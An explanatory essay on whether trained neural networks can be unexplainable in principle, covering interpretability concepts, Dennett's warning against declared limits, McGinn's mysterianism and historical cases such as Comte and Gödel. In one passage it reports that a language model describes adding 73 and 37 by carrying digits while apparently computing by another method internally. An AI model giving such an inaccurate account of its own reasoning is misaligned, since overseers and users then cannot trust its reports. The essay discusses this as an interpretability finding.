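# Whether learned models can be unexplainable in principle, and what that means for interpretability research

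## What would it mean for a trained network to be unexplainable, in principle or in practice?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These networks translate text, recognise faces and run chatbots. Programmers write the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. The result often works very well, but nobody can say how a large network does most of what it does. Interpretability research tries to find out. Some philosophers hold that part of this ignorance is permanent, while many interpretability researchers work on the assumption that it will shrink.

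The basic unit of a network, loosely called a neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (often one that turns negative values into zero). The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A language model first converts its input text into numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these pieces, or tokens, with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers. The layers adjust these lists based on the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

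The weights start out random, so the network's first predictions are useless. Training feeds the network real text and computes a penalty at each position, the loss L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the loss, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The rule includes nothing specific to grammar or arithmetic. If a trained network can add, it is because weights that perform addition happened to lower the loss.

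Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the data, but not the final values of the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the network solves its task. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) likewise distinguishes the training procedure, which is so transparent that students in a first course write their own version of it, from the trained network, which is opaque.

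A network's developers have the exact value of every weight and can rerun any computation exactly, but this doesn't get them very far in understanding it. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson describes the inside of a model as "just a bunch of numbers". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that the whole network could be written as a single enormous formula, but think the formula would be useless on its own because it would redescribe the network without explaining what it does in any particular situation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,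 compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move any atom at will, but still doesn't understand the system the atoms make up.

### What would count as an explanation

An explanation answers a why-question. A good one also lets people predict what the system will do in untried cases and know what to change to make it behave differently, which is why causes matter here. On the account Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Networks are unusually well suited to this test because a researcher can overwrite any internal number and run the same input again.

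In a posthumous 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that one has to understand an information-processing system at three levels. For a hand-written chess program, the computational level is what the program does, which is to pick a move that is likely to win from a given board. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents the game. It might look three moves ahead along every line, count a knight as three points and a rook as five, and take the line with the best total, or it might look positions up in a stored library. The implementation level is the compiled code running on a processor. Knowing that the program is designed to win doesn't help an opponent, and a diagram of the chip doesn't help much. But if she learns that the search stops after three moves, she can set a trap that takes effect on the fourth.

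For a trained network, the top and bottom levels are reasonably well understood, and the gap is mostly in the middle, at the level of the algorithm. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, yet capabilities still appear that nobody would have predicted from these. The borders between the levels are not sharp. Keller and Eisenmann call the matrix multiplications the computer's algorithm, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat them as implementation, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that networks blur this line, so a good explanation may have parts on both sides of it. Treating the arithmetic as implementation seems the better convention, because otherwise the algorithm would count as known as soon as someone had written the code, and the puzzle would disappear by definition.

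### Features, circuits and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that cause it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts it with reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which is easier and useful now but may not stay reliable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field more narrowly. Under their definition, an explanation must concern the network itself, name parts that are really there, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output and be falsifiable. Because these explanations cover only the network, even a perfect one may leave much unexplained about a commercial chatbot, which combines the network with search tools, sampling rules and sometimes other networks.

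Researchers first look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its internal activity, such as a sentence being in French. A feature usually doesn't correspond to a single neuron, so researchers have to propose that it exists and then check. Finding that the activity carries some information isn't enough to show that the network represents it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add two requirements. The network has to use the information, so that removing it damages performance. It must also be possible for the representation to be wrong, which researchers can test by planting the activity where it doesn't belong and seeing whether the network treats the input as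 if it had the feature. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small but complete example from OpenAI. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The researchers took a model that had learned this rule and pruned it to the smallest set of parts that could still do the task, switching off the others by fixing each at its average activity. This left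 five channels that carry information between layers, two neurons in the first layer and a single attention step in layer 10 (attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones). The neurons produce one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. The attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still works with everything else removed, and the model fails without the circuit's few connections. OpenAI had made the analysis easier by forcing most of the model's weights to zero during training, and the model was far smaller than commercial ones.

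An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what goes on inside the network, as well as its outputs. A language model asked how it got 73 + 37 = 110 will typically reply that it added the digits and carried the one. Gyges reports that, on the best current account of the internals, the model instead appears to turn the numbers into positions on a circle or helix and add them by rotating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the model's reply behaviourally faithful, because the procedure it describes gives the right outputs, but not explanatorily faithful, which would require its intermediate steps to match the network's activity layer by layer.

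### Four things to settle first

The claim that a network is unexplainable has no definite meaning until we specify who has to understand the explanation, which question it answers, how accurate it must be, and what tools are allowed.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined opacity relative to a knower. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) cites his definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to a knower X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know everything in the process that is relevant to knowing how it works. The knower trying to explain a trained network may be an unaided human, a human with software, or another AI system, and the network could be essentially opaque to one but not to another.

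Different people also want to know different things. Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates the risk of a bank loan. The clerk who enters the data needs to know the format for a date of birth, and the officer who decides needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator wants to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the score, and the engineer who has to correct that needs to know which internal variables cause it. The regulator can have a full answer while the engineer has none. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the question of why training produced this particular network, and argues that full access to the learning mechanism does not answer it. Someone could in theory understand every circuit in a finished network and still not know why gradient descent arrived at those circuits.

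When people discuss whether a network can be explained, the condition they most often leave out is how accurate the explanation must be. *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), a post by the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, makes this point in a line that Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Vaintrob illustrates it with two extremes. At one extreme, a table that records only which token tends to follow the previous two or three accounts for almost all of the drop in loss between random weights and a trained 80-billion-parameter Llama model (Llama is Meta's family of language models). The table clearly doesn't explain Llama, and the comparison misleads partly because loss is a logarithm. A gap of one unit means that the better model gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability, on a geometric average, so the small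 remaining gap in loss contains nearly everything that makes the model useful. At the other extreme, if an explanation must account for all the noise that training left in the weights, no network of any size has ever been explained or ever will be.

Vaintrob thinks a sensible explanation should be able to leave out some of what a network has learned, even parts that lower the loss. A large model may use some of its weights to store one quotation from obscure fan fiction, and it would be odd to call the model mysterious because nobody had traced that part. How much an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that guaranteeing a model's safety requires far more precision than steering it roughly, and they add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one must also name the metric. The metric matters because an explanation can score almost perfectly on average loss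 and still miss the one input in a million on which the network does something disastrous.

A limit on explaining a network is practical if it comes from present methods, effort or computing power. It is a limit in principle if, for a stated explainer, question and level of accuracy, more time, money or better tools would not remove it. Not all writers on opacity draw the line here. Zednik reads the impossibility in Humphreys's definition of essential opacity as practical, because it depends on the knower's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, "essentially" opaque is a much weaker description than it sounds, since a system could stop being so when computers get cheaper.

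The fact that nobody wrote a network's procedure does not show that nobody could work it out, so a claim that the network is unexplainable in principle needs some further argument. Nobody wrote OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks, for example, yet its steps fit into a short paragraph. Two papers nevertheless infer opacity in principle from how networks learn. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. It reasonably attributes the practical opacity to the number of weights and connections, and attributes the opacity in principle to the fact that such systems form their own models of the data. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that one cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the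 algorithm developed autonomously during training.

### Five different things the word can mean

Even with the explainer, the question, the accuracy and the tools all stated, "unexplainable" covers at least five situations.

A trained network may be unexplainable because no explanation exists. If two strangers at a bus stop are wearing the same green hat, one because it was a birthday present and the other because it was on sale, each hat has an explanation, but the match is a coincidence. A network's arithmetic accounts for every output, so an explanation can be missing only for higher-level questions, such as what rule the network follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may have memorised their answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels, for example, can only memorise them, so there is no general rule to find.

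A network could also be unexplainable because an explanation exists but no feasible method will find it. A forgotten password on an encrypted drive is a similar case. If the password is twenty random keyboard characters, anyone could read it once it was found, but a machine making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10²⁰ years to try every possibility. Strictly speaking, more time would remove this limit, but no one will ever have that much time, so anyone who uses the phrase "unexplainable in principle" has to decide whether it covers such cases.

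A network may also be unexplainable in practice because its explanation is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Nearly every odd spelling in English has a reason, and a patient reader can follow any one of them, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Gyges predicts that some very efficient networks will be like this, because they waste nothing and so no account of them can be shorter than the network itself. How much this limits understanding depends heavily on who or what is doing the explaining and on the question. Software that searches a dictionary is very helpful for learning about one word, but much less so for understanding English spelling as a whole.

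A trained network may have a short, available explanation that the people studying it cannot understand. A family dog is in a similar position every autumn, when the clocks go back and its dinner comes an hour late. Everyone in the house knows why, but no one can explain it to the dog. Human examples are hard to find because anyone who could describe one would already have understood it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture of explanatory optimism is, roughly, that people studying networks are capable of understanding such explanations.

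Finally, a network may be unexplained only because nobody has found the explanation yet. If two garages fail to trace a rattle that a car makes at fifty miles an hour, no one thinks the rattle is beyond human understanding. It needs a better mechanic or a longer look. This is the most ordinary of the five situations, and the only one that is plainly a limit in practice.

A researcher who studies a network for years without finding a rule that explains it cannot tell from that failure alone which of the five cases she faces. The rule may be absent, out of reach of any search, too long, too strange, or not yet found. Her failure therefore does not justify declaring the network unexplainable, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought such declarations were liable to stop people from looking.

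## What did Dennett warn against, and does declaring a limit stop inquiry?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University, spent much of his career arguing that science can explain consciousness. His warning about declared limits comes from that work. He first directed the warning at dualism, Descartes's view that the mind is a non-physical thing that interacts with the brain.

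Dennett rejected dualism early in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), before setting out his own theory. Newman, in *Dennett's Consciousness Explained*, reads this as a choice of method. Newman observes that few well-known dualists try to explain how a non-physical mind works, that none has a research programme on how it relates to the body, and that most openly say they think nobody can answer that question. Dennett wrote that "accepting dualism is giving up" because someone who accepts their view has no research to do next.

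In *Living on the Edge*, a reply to seven essays about the book, Dennett (1993) later described his refusal as a self-imposed rule never to put "and then a miracle happens" into a theory. The rule allows for things that nobody can explain yet. Newton could not explain how gravity acts across empty space, and geneticists worked with Mendel's genes for decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Dennett calls such stopgaps brilliant. He objects only to positing something that one has reason to believe must be inexplicable. He was willing to take the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey seriously, even though Humphrey called his own position a kind of dualism, because Humphrey still undertook to meet the demands of objective science.

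Dennett agreed that consciousness was a mystery, but he defined a mystery as "a phenomenon that people don't know how to think about—yet" (reprinted in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Daniel C. Dennett*). The origin of the universe, reproduction and the apparent design of living things were all mysteries once. Scientists still lack final answers to many questions about them, but they can tell the sensible questions from the confused ones and know how to look for better answers. Dennett calls these mysteries tamed. By his definition, calling something a mystery means that people are confused about it now, without implying how long the confusion will last.

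*The Magic of Consciousness*, a guide to one of Dennett's filmed lectures, gives a small example of how a mystery can be tamed. People have taken déjà vu, the feeling of having lived through a moment before, as a sign that time is circular or that souls migrate. Dennett, drawing on the psychiatrist Pierre Janet, supposes that the brain contains a familiarity detector and that signals from the eye reach it along two channels. If one channel lags by a few milliseconds, the detector treats the late copy as something familiar. Or there may be only one channel and a detector that occasionally misfires. The person having the experience could not tell which of these had happened, but an experimenter might. Both guesses may be wrong, but researchers can test them.

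In the same lecture, Dennett discusses "real magic", building on a remark by Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about street magic in India. When people asked Siegel whether his subject was real magic, he had to answer no, because they meant miracles and he was writing about conjuring tricks. So the only magic that anyone can perform does not count as real magic. Dennett thinks many people, including some scientists, treat consciousness in the same way. They assume, almost by definition, that it is beyond explanation, and if someone explains something, they conclude that it was never consciousness. No research could change the mind of a person who reasons like this, because she would conclude from every success that the researchers had been studying something else.

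### The warning as an argument

Dennett did not set out his warning step by step, but these texts support a reconstruction:

1. To believe that a phenomenon is beyond explanation is to believe that no future inquiry would explain it.
2. A person who believes this has no reason to look for an explanation, and would not accept any finding as part of one.
3. Bafflement is poor evidence that a phenomenon is beyond explanation, because life and reproduction once baffled people just as thoroughly.
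4. If an explanation does exist, people who have stopped looking are unlikely to find it.

Conclusion: investigators should keep inexplicability out of their theories and carry on as if there were an explanation to find.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. In *Consciousness Explained*, an interview recorded in 2004, Frankish asked Dennett about philosophers who think science will never explain how experiences feel. Dennett replied that they were mistaking "a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". He meant that they could not picture an explanation and took this as a discovery about the world.

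The conclusion concerns what investigators should do. It does not imply that everything has an explanation, or that humans could understand every explanation. A detective who assumes that a case is solvable will probably interview more witnesses than one who assumes it is hopeless, but her assumption does not create evidence. Dennett accepted this in *Living on the Edge*, where he allows that there may be miracles and says only that science should never posit them. He also says that he never claimed to have refuted dualism, and that it can no more be definitively refuted than the theory that the universe is five minutes old and merely looks older.

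Part of Dennett's case against dualism was that it puts the mind beyond the reach of science. The philosopher John Foster, a dualist who wrote one of the seven essays, objected that this does not make dualism false. As a point of logic, he is plainly right. If minds are non-physical, a rule against saying so will keep researchers working on the wrong theory. Dennett does not really contest this. He answers that avoiding dualism is his way of keeping the scientific enterprise going.

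Foster also argued that every explanation stops somewhere. Physicists explain a great deal with a few basic laws that they can't explain further, so he saw no reason to ask more of a dualist. Dennett replied that he was asking for less, since he would accept any dualist explanation of anything in psychology, provided it was spelled out and not empty. Newman adds that saying a particle just is the way it is, when a line or two can describe it completely, is very different from saying so of something as complicated and variable as a human mind. Foster's point still somewhat weakens the warning, because physicists have always accepted some brute facts and continued their research. But an unexplained stopping point is a problem when it covers what people wanted to understand.

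Elsewhere in their exchange, Foster suggested that brains might not obey the same physical laws as everything else. Newman thinks this would immediately raise new questions, such as how being inside a brain could change a particle's behaviour. A dualist who took up those questions would have a research programme. If so, inquiry stops because dualists decline to say anything further about the mind they have posited, not because they claim it is non-physical.

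### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Some philosophers agree with Dennett that the mind is part of nature but doubt that humans will ever explain it. Their terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Reflections on Language* (1975), which distinguishes problems that human minds are equipped to solve from mysteries that will always elude them. Dennett used "mystery" differently, for something people cannot yet think about.

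Chomsky's reason is that if we are "biological organisms, not angels", much of what we want to understand may lie beyond our cognitive limits (quoted in Murphy, 2025). He also considers these limits fortunate, because an intelligence without any would have no internal structure. For example, he holds that children pick up human languages because their minds are built for languages of a certain type, and that the same built-in features make other possible languages unlearnable. Murphy objects that it is presumptuous to call a particular problem unsolvable in principle, since it is hard to see how anyone could know this today.

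The British philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show how one could know that such a limit exists. His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* defines a kind of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory when none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are no less real for that, and McGinn insists that the same is true of properties closed to humans. If humans cannot grasp what links consciousness to the brain, the link may still be as ordinary as the one between the liver and bile. McGinn therefore thinks his view makes consciousness less miraculous, because it attributes the strangeness to a human limitation rather than to anything eerie in nature.

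McGinn grants that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so he offers a separate argument. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, accounts for consciousness, and considers how people might discover it. Introspection shows them their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Looking at the brain shows them things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the link between the brain and consciousness intelligible.

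That leaves inference, the usual way scientists learn about things they cannot see. On McGinn's account, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller objects of the same general sort as those around them. Applied to the brain, this method yields only more spatial parts. He argues that even a freer kind of inference would fail, because scientists posit what they need to explain their data, and explaining purely physical data never requires anything that would explain consciousness. He concludes that humans are closed to P. Even descendants with enormous frontal lobes and greater intelligence would fail, as long as they formed their concepts of the brain from perception and introspection.

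McGinn leaves open whether the mind-body problem is relatively or absolutely closed. A problem is relatively closed if one kind of mind can't solve it but another could, as humans can do arithmetic that armadillos cannot. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn suspects that a mind able to think about brains without relying on the senses, as people think about numbers, might find the problem easy.

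Such views are usually called mysterianism, and some critics now apply the term to people who say that nobody understands neural networks. According to *Cognitive closure (philosophy)*, an encyclopedia article, the philosopher Owen Flanagan called McGinn's position the "new mysterianism". *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* suggests that if people could work out the limits of their own minds, they might set aside some problems they cannot solve. That would stop inquiry into those problems, but it could free people to work on others, so defenders of mysterianism need not see it as a reason for despair.

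### The monkey and the question

Dennett's review of McGinn's book on the subject, *The Brain and its Boundaries* (*Times Literary Supplement*, 1991), was scathing. Yet Dennett does not dispute that there could in principle be phenomena humans will never understand. He was embarrassed that McGinn had reached a verdict on consciousness after so little investigation. Dennett remarks that even Richard Feynman, who used to say that nobody understood quantum physics, did not add that nobody ever would.

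One of Dennett's objections is that McGinn judged the limits of human understanding by what a bare brain can do. A bare brain probably cannot manage long division, let alone calculus, but people use paper, blackboards and computers, and a claim about the limits of their understanding has to account for what these tools make possible. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) extends the point to other people, since language lets each person draw on the mental work of everyone else. Dennett calls the comparison with animals "pseudo-biological" because it ignores language, the biological difference that matters most.

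Dennett also objects to the monkey example. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it is not baffled at all, because it cannot understand questions about electrons either. Humans do understand the questions about consciousness, and McGinn's book is full of them. Dennett says that to make his case, McGinn should produce an actual creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

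In his 1989 paper, McGinn had imagined a "Humean mind", named after David Hume, that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it might notice that some things needed explaining and stay puzzled by them forever. McGinn adds that human children are often in this position for a while. Neither case is quite what Dennett asked for, because the Humean mind is imaginary and the children's limits are temporary. But the Humean mind does show that the idea is coherent, which is enough if the claim is only that closure is possible.

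Another reply is that the analogy with animals doesn't need such a creature. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, separates two kinds of closure. Some things may be closed to an animal because it has no language in which to ask about them. Other cases of closure have nothing to do with asking questions, and if animals have limits of that kind, humans may have them too, however good they are at asking. The argument shows only that human closure is a possibility worth taking seriously. Demircioğlu compares it to the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways.

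Dennett's best-known reply uses one of Chomsky's own claims against him. Chomsky holds that a person who knows a language can understand an unlimited number of its sentences. Dennett imagines the best possible account of free will, written in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. If we can understand every English sentence, he asks, why couldn't we understand that book? Uriah Kriegel, another critic of McGinn, goes further and argues that understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers.

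Neither argument settles the matter. Being able to parse a sentence is not the same as having the concepts it uses. Most English speakers can see that "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" is a grammatical sentence without having any idea what it means. They could learn, of course, by working back through the definitions to ideas they already have. McGinn's claim is that for some truths no such chain of definitions would connect with anything a human can grasp, and pointing out that the book would be in English does not show that he is wrong. Kriegel's principle also looks too strong, as Demircioğlu points out. Many people think they understand the question of what it is like to be a bat, and also think they could never know the answer. (Dennett would deny that the answer is out of reach.)

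McGinn later reversed the point about questions in *Interrogative Closure*. People can ask infinitely many questions, but that doesn't mean they can ask every question, and it would be biologically odd if they could. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons because it has no idea that there is anything to be puzzled about. Humans may be in the same position about something else, and they would have no sense of missing anything.

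The argument that humans cannot understand consciousness is weaker than the argument that some things may be beyond us. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, agrees that if the world exists independently of human minds, parts of it may be beyond them, but he points out that this establishes only a possibility. He also finds a conflict in McGinn's case. McGinn says that the property that explains consciousness is natural, and that humans cannot grasp it because it is not spatial. But Descartes's dualism is usually called unnatural because it explains the mind by something non-spatial, so McGinn's reason for thinking we cannot grasp the property undermines his claim that it is natural. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, finds McGinn's three main arguments for permanent mysteries in philosophy generally inconclusive.

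Trivial questions that nobody will ever answer are easy to find. One example, from Marzeda's *Are there unanswerable questions?*, is which two natural numbers no human will ever add together. If someone named a pair, a reader would be tempted to add them. Marzeda doubts that any important question is like this.

Despite the tone of their exchanges, Dennett and his opponents thus both accept that human understanding may have limits. They disagree about whether anyone has found such a limit, and about whose understanding is at issue. McGinn means any mind that forms its concepts from perception and introspection, while Dennett means a society of people with language, instruments and computers.

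### What happened after people declared limits

Whether such declarations stop research is a historical question, and the standard example comes from the French philosopher Auguste Comte. In 1835, in the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive*, Comte wrote that astronomers could hope to learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but could never by any means study their chemical composition. This was a reasonable view, since nobody could fetch a piece of a star and only their light reached Earth.

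Light turned out to be enough to identify elements in the Sun and other stars. Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in the 1810s, without knowing what caused them. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff, working with Robert Bunsen in Heidelberg, showed that each element absorbs and gives off light at its own set of wavelengths. Some of the dark lines matched those of sodium, because sunlight had passed through sodium vapour as it left the Sun. Astronomers soon applied the method to other stars, and in 1868 they found a line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element. It came from helium, which chemists did not isolate on Earth until 1895.

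Comte was wrong, but there is little sign that he delayed anyone. Kirchhoff and Bunsen published their results within 25 years of his claim, which is not long for a discovery of that size.

Emil du Bois-Reymond, a German physiologist, made a more careful claim in a lecture at Leipzig in 1872. Scientists were used to saying *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about things they had yet to explain. He said they would have to say *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know", about two matters: the ultimate nature of matter and force, and how consciousness arises from matter. He argued that even someone who knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain would not see why those motions came with a feeling of pain. In a later lecture he listed seven "world riddles" and kept *ignorabimus* for only some of them. He thought the origin of life, for example, was extremely difficult to explain but not beyond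 reach.

Nobody has yet proved du Bois-Reymond right or wrong about consciousness, and McGinn's position is closely related to his. Du Bois-Reymond's lecture did not silence people. He spent his own career measuring electrical signals in nerves. His slogan irritated the mathematician David Hilbert so much that Hilbert campaigned against it for decades. Hilbert told a congress in Paris in 1900 that mathematics has no *ignorabimus*, and repeated this in a speech at Königsberg in 1930.

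The example Dennett relied on most was life. Some biologists once held that living things contained a special vital force, and the nature of life could look like a permanent mystery. The philosopher Richard Rorty, reviewing Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* in the London Review of Books, wrote that people became less inclined to talk about an insoluble mystery of life after the discovery of the double helix and the details of how cells build their molecules. Nobody had to refute the vital force directly, because biologists had explained growth and inheritance piece by piece, leaving little for it to explain.

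Declaring a limit has sometimes stopped people from working on a problem, however. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or for squaring the circle (constructing a square with the same area as a circle, using only ruler and compass). The Academy was right to stop because it had seen a great many attempts fail, even though no one had proved that squaring the circle was impossible until Ferdinand von Lindemann completed a proof in 1882.

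These cases don't support the strongest form of Dennett's practical claim. Comte did not halt the study of starlight, and du Bois-Reymond provoked at least one famous opponent. But the historical record is biased. Comte's mistake is famous because someone ignored it and succeeded. If a declaration persuaded everyone who might have proved it wrong, no history of science would list it as a mistake. The cases do support the weaker claim that a person who believes a problem is hopeless will probably leave it alone, and that the damage depends on how many people share the belief and whether they control the money and the laboratories.

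### Limits that people proved

Hilbert wanted a single system of axioms and rules with which mathematicians could, in principle, settle every mathematical question. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that this was impossible even for arithmetic. He assigned a number to every formula and proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, which in effect states that the system contains no proof of G.

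Suppose the system proves only true statements. If it proved G, then G would be false, which contradicts that assumption. So the system does not prove G, which means G is true. Since G is true, the system cannot prove G's negation either. The result applies to every system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. Adding G as an axiom produces a larger system with its own undecidable sentence.

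Five years later the English mathematician Alan Turing proved a limit on mechanical procedures in general. In the form that textbooks now give, the argument starts by supposing that there is a program H that can take any program and any input and always correctly determine whether that program would eventually stop on that input. One could then write another program, D, which takes a program as its input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

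These results ended a hope, but they started far more research than they stopped. To prove his theorem, Turing had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and the imaginary machine he described became the foundation of theoretical computer science. Logicians then asked which problems such a machine can decide. By 1970 they had shown that no general method can tell whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has integer solutions, which answered another question Hilbert had posed in 1900. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936 by using a principle from outside it, which Gödel's work had left open as a possibility. Programmers still prove that particular programs stop, because Turing ruled out only a single method that works for all programs. Whether his result limits what anyone can find out about a neural network depends on what one asks about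 the network.

Unlike Comte, Gödel had a proof. His proofs were useful partly because they showed which method fails and under what conditions, so anyone could see what would have to change. Gentzen could look for a principle outside arithmetic because he knew that none of the principles inside it would work.

Comte's claim could have been useful in the same way if he had made it narrower. Nobody can learn a star's chemistry by measuring its shape, distance, size and motion, which suggests that astronomers needed to measure some other property of starlight. Comte went wrong by adding that no other means could succeed either. He had no list of all possible means and no argument that covered the ones nobody had thought of.

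McGinn falls somewhere in between. He specifies which kind of mind cannot answer which question, and he allows that a very different mind might do better. But his key premise, that no spatial property of the brain could explain consciousness, is much weaker. He supports it by asking readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicting that they will fail. They may well fail, but that would reflect the limits of their imaginations. Few people in 1835 could have imagined learning the Sun's chemistry from dark lines in its spectrum. Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's argument and observed that, without them, the sentences would be bare assertions in need of support.

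A declared limit is more useful when its author specifies what cannot be done, by whom and with what tools, and gives an argument that also covers tools not yet invented. Such an argument is very hard to make outside mathematics, but it matters most for Dennett's warning, because without it the only way to test the limit is to keep trying to get past it.

### Dennett on machines that explain themselves

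Dennett's clearest remarks on opaque AI systems come from an interview with Will Knight for a 2017 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI". The article was about deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, and how hard it is to find out why such a network gives the answers it does. Dennett thought the question was what standards people should demand of the machines and of themselves. He did not find it alarming in itself that people had built systems that could do things their makers did not know how to do. In his most recent book, he had treated this as a natural part of the evolution of intelligence.

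Dennett advised that if people are going to rely on these systems, they should understand as well as possible how and why the systems produce their answers. He neither promised a complete explanation nor said one was impossible. He also thought people should be as wary of a machine's account of itself as they are of one another's. If a system can't do better than humans at explaining what it is doing, he said, "then don't trust it".

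That is a demanding standard, even though humans are poor at explaining themselves. Dennett had argued for years that people have no special authority about the workings of their own minds. Someone having déjà vu can report the feeling but does not know what mechanism produced it. Similarly, the language model's explanation that it carried the one when adding 73 and 37 describes a method it apparently did not use. By Dennett's standard, its users should not trust that explanation. Researchers can still examine the network directly, as neuroscientists study the brains of people who cannot explain how their own brains work.

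## Do we already understand neural networks because we built them?

Some researchers deny that trained networks are mysterious. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people who call networks black boxes are applying mysterianism, a view about the human mind, to machines whose mechanism engineers already know. Guest and colleagues consider this inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, because it helps sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

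Guest and colleagues argue that engineers know a network's structure because they designed and built it. Engineers also know what the network is for and what mathematical function, from inputs to target outputs, they are asking it to approximate. Networks still do things that nobody predicted, but Guest and colleagues reply that pendulums and databases do too, and that experts understand how those work.

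One of their examples is the double pendulum, in which a second rod hangs from the end of the first. Physicists know its equations exactly, yet releasing it twice from almost the same position can soon lead to very different motions. Nobody concludes from this that physicists don't understand pendulums, so surprising behavior in networks is not enough to show that nobody understands them.

Knowing the target function, however, only tells engineers what they asked for on the training examples, so they still have to find out what function the model learned. A language model's target at each position is the token that came next in the training text. If a user types a sentence that no one has ever written, there is no target, but the model still produces an output.

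### The choice that nobody made

In June 2026 Alon Zakai, who publishes online as kripken, wrote a reply to the preprint. He accepts that engineers understand the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, but says they don't understand the middle one, the algorithm.

His main example is a hand-written chess program, which an opponent can trap once she knows how far ahead it looks. If the program only looks up positions in a stored list, she can play a few odd moves until the position is not on the list, then wait for it to blunder. This would not work against a program that calculates ahead, even though both programs have the same purpose and could run on the same computer.

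The programmer decided whether that program would calculate or use a list, but nobody makes this decision when engineers train a network to play chess. This is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean when they write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) makes a similar point about any system found by a search process. If we were handed a perfect network, we might discover by testing that it worked, but we would need further scientific work to learn how.

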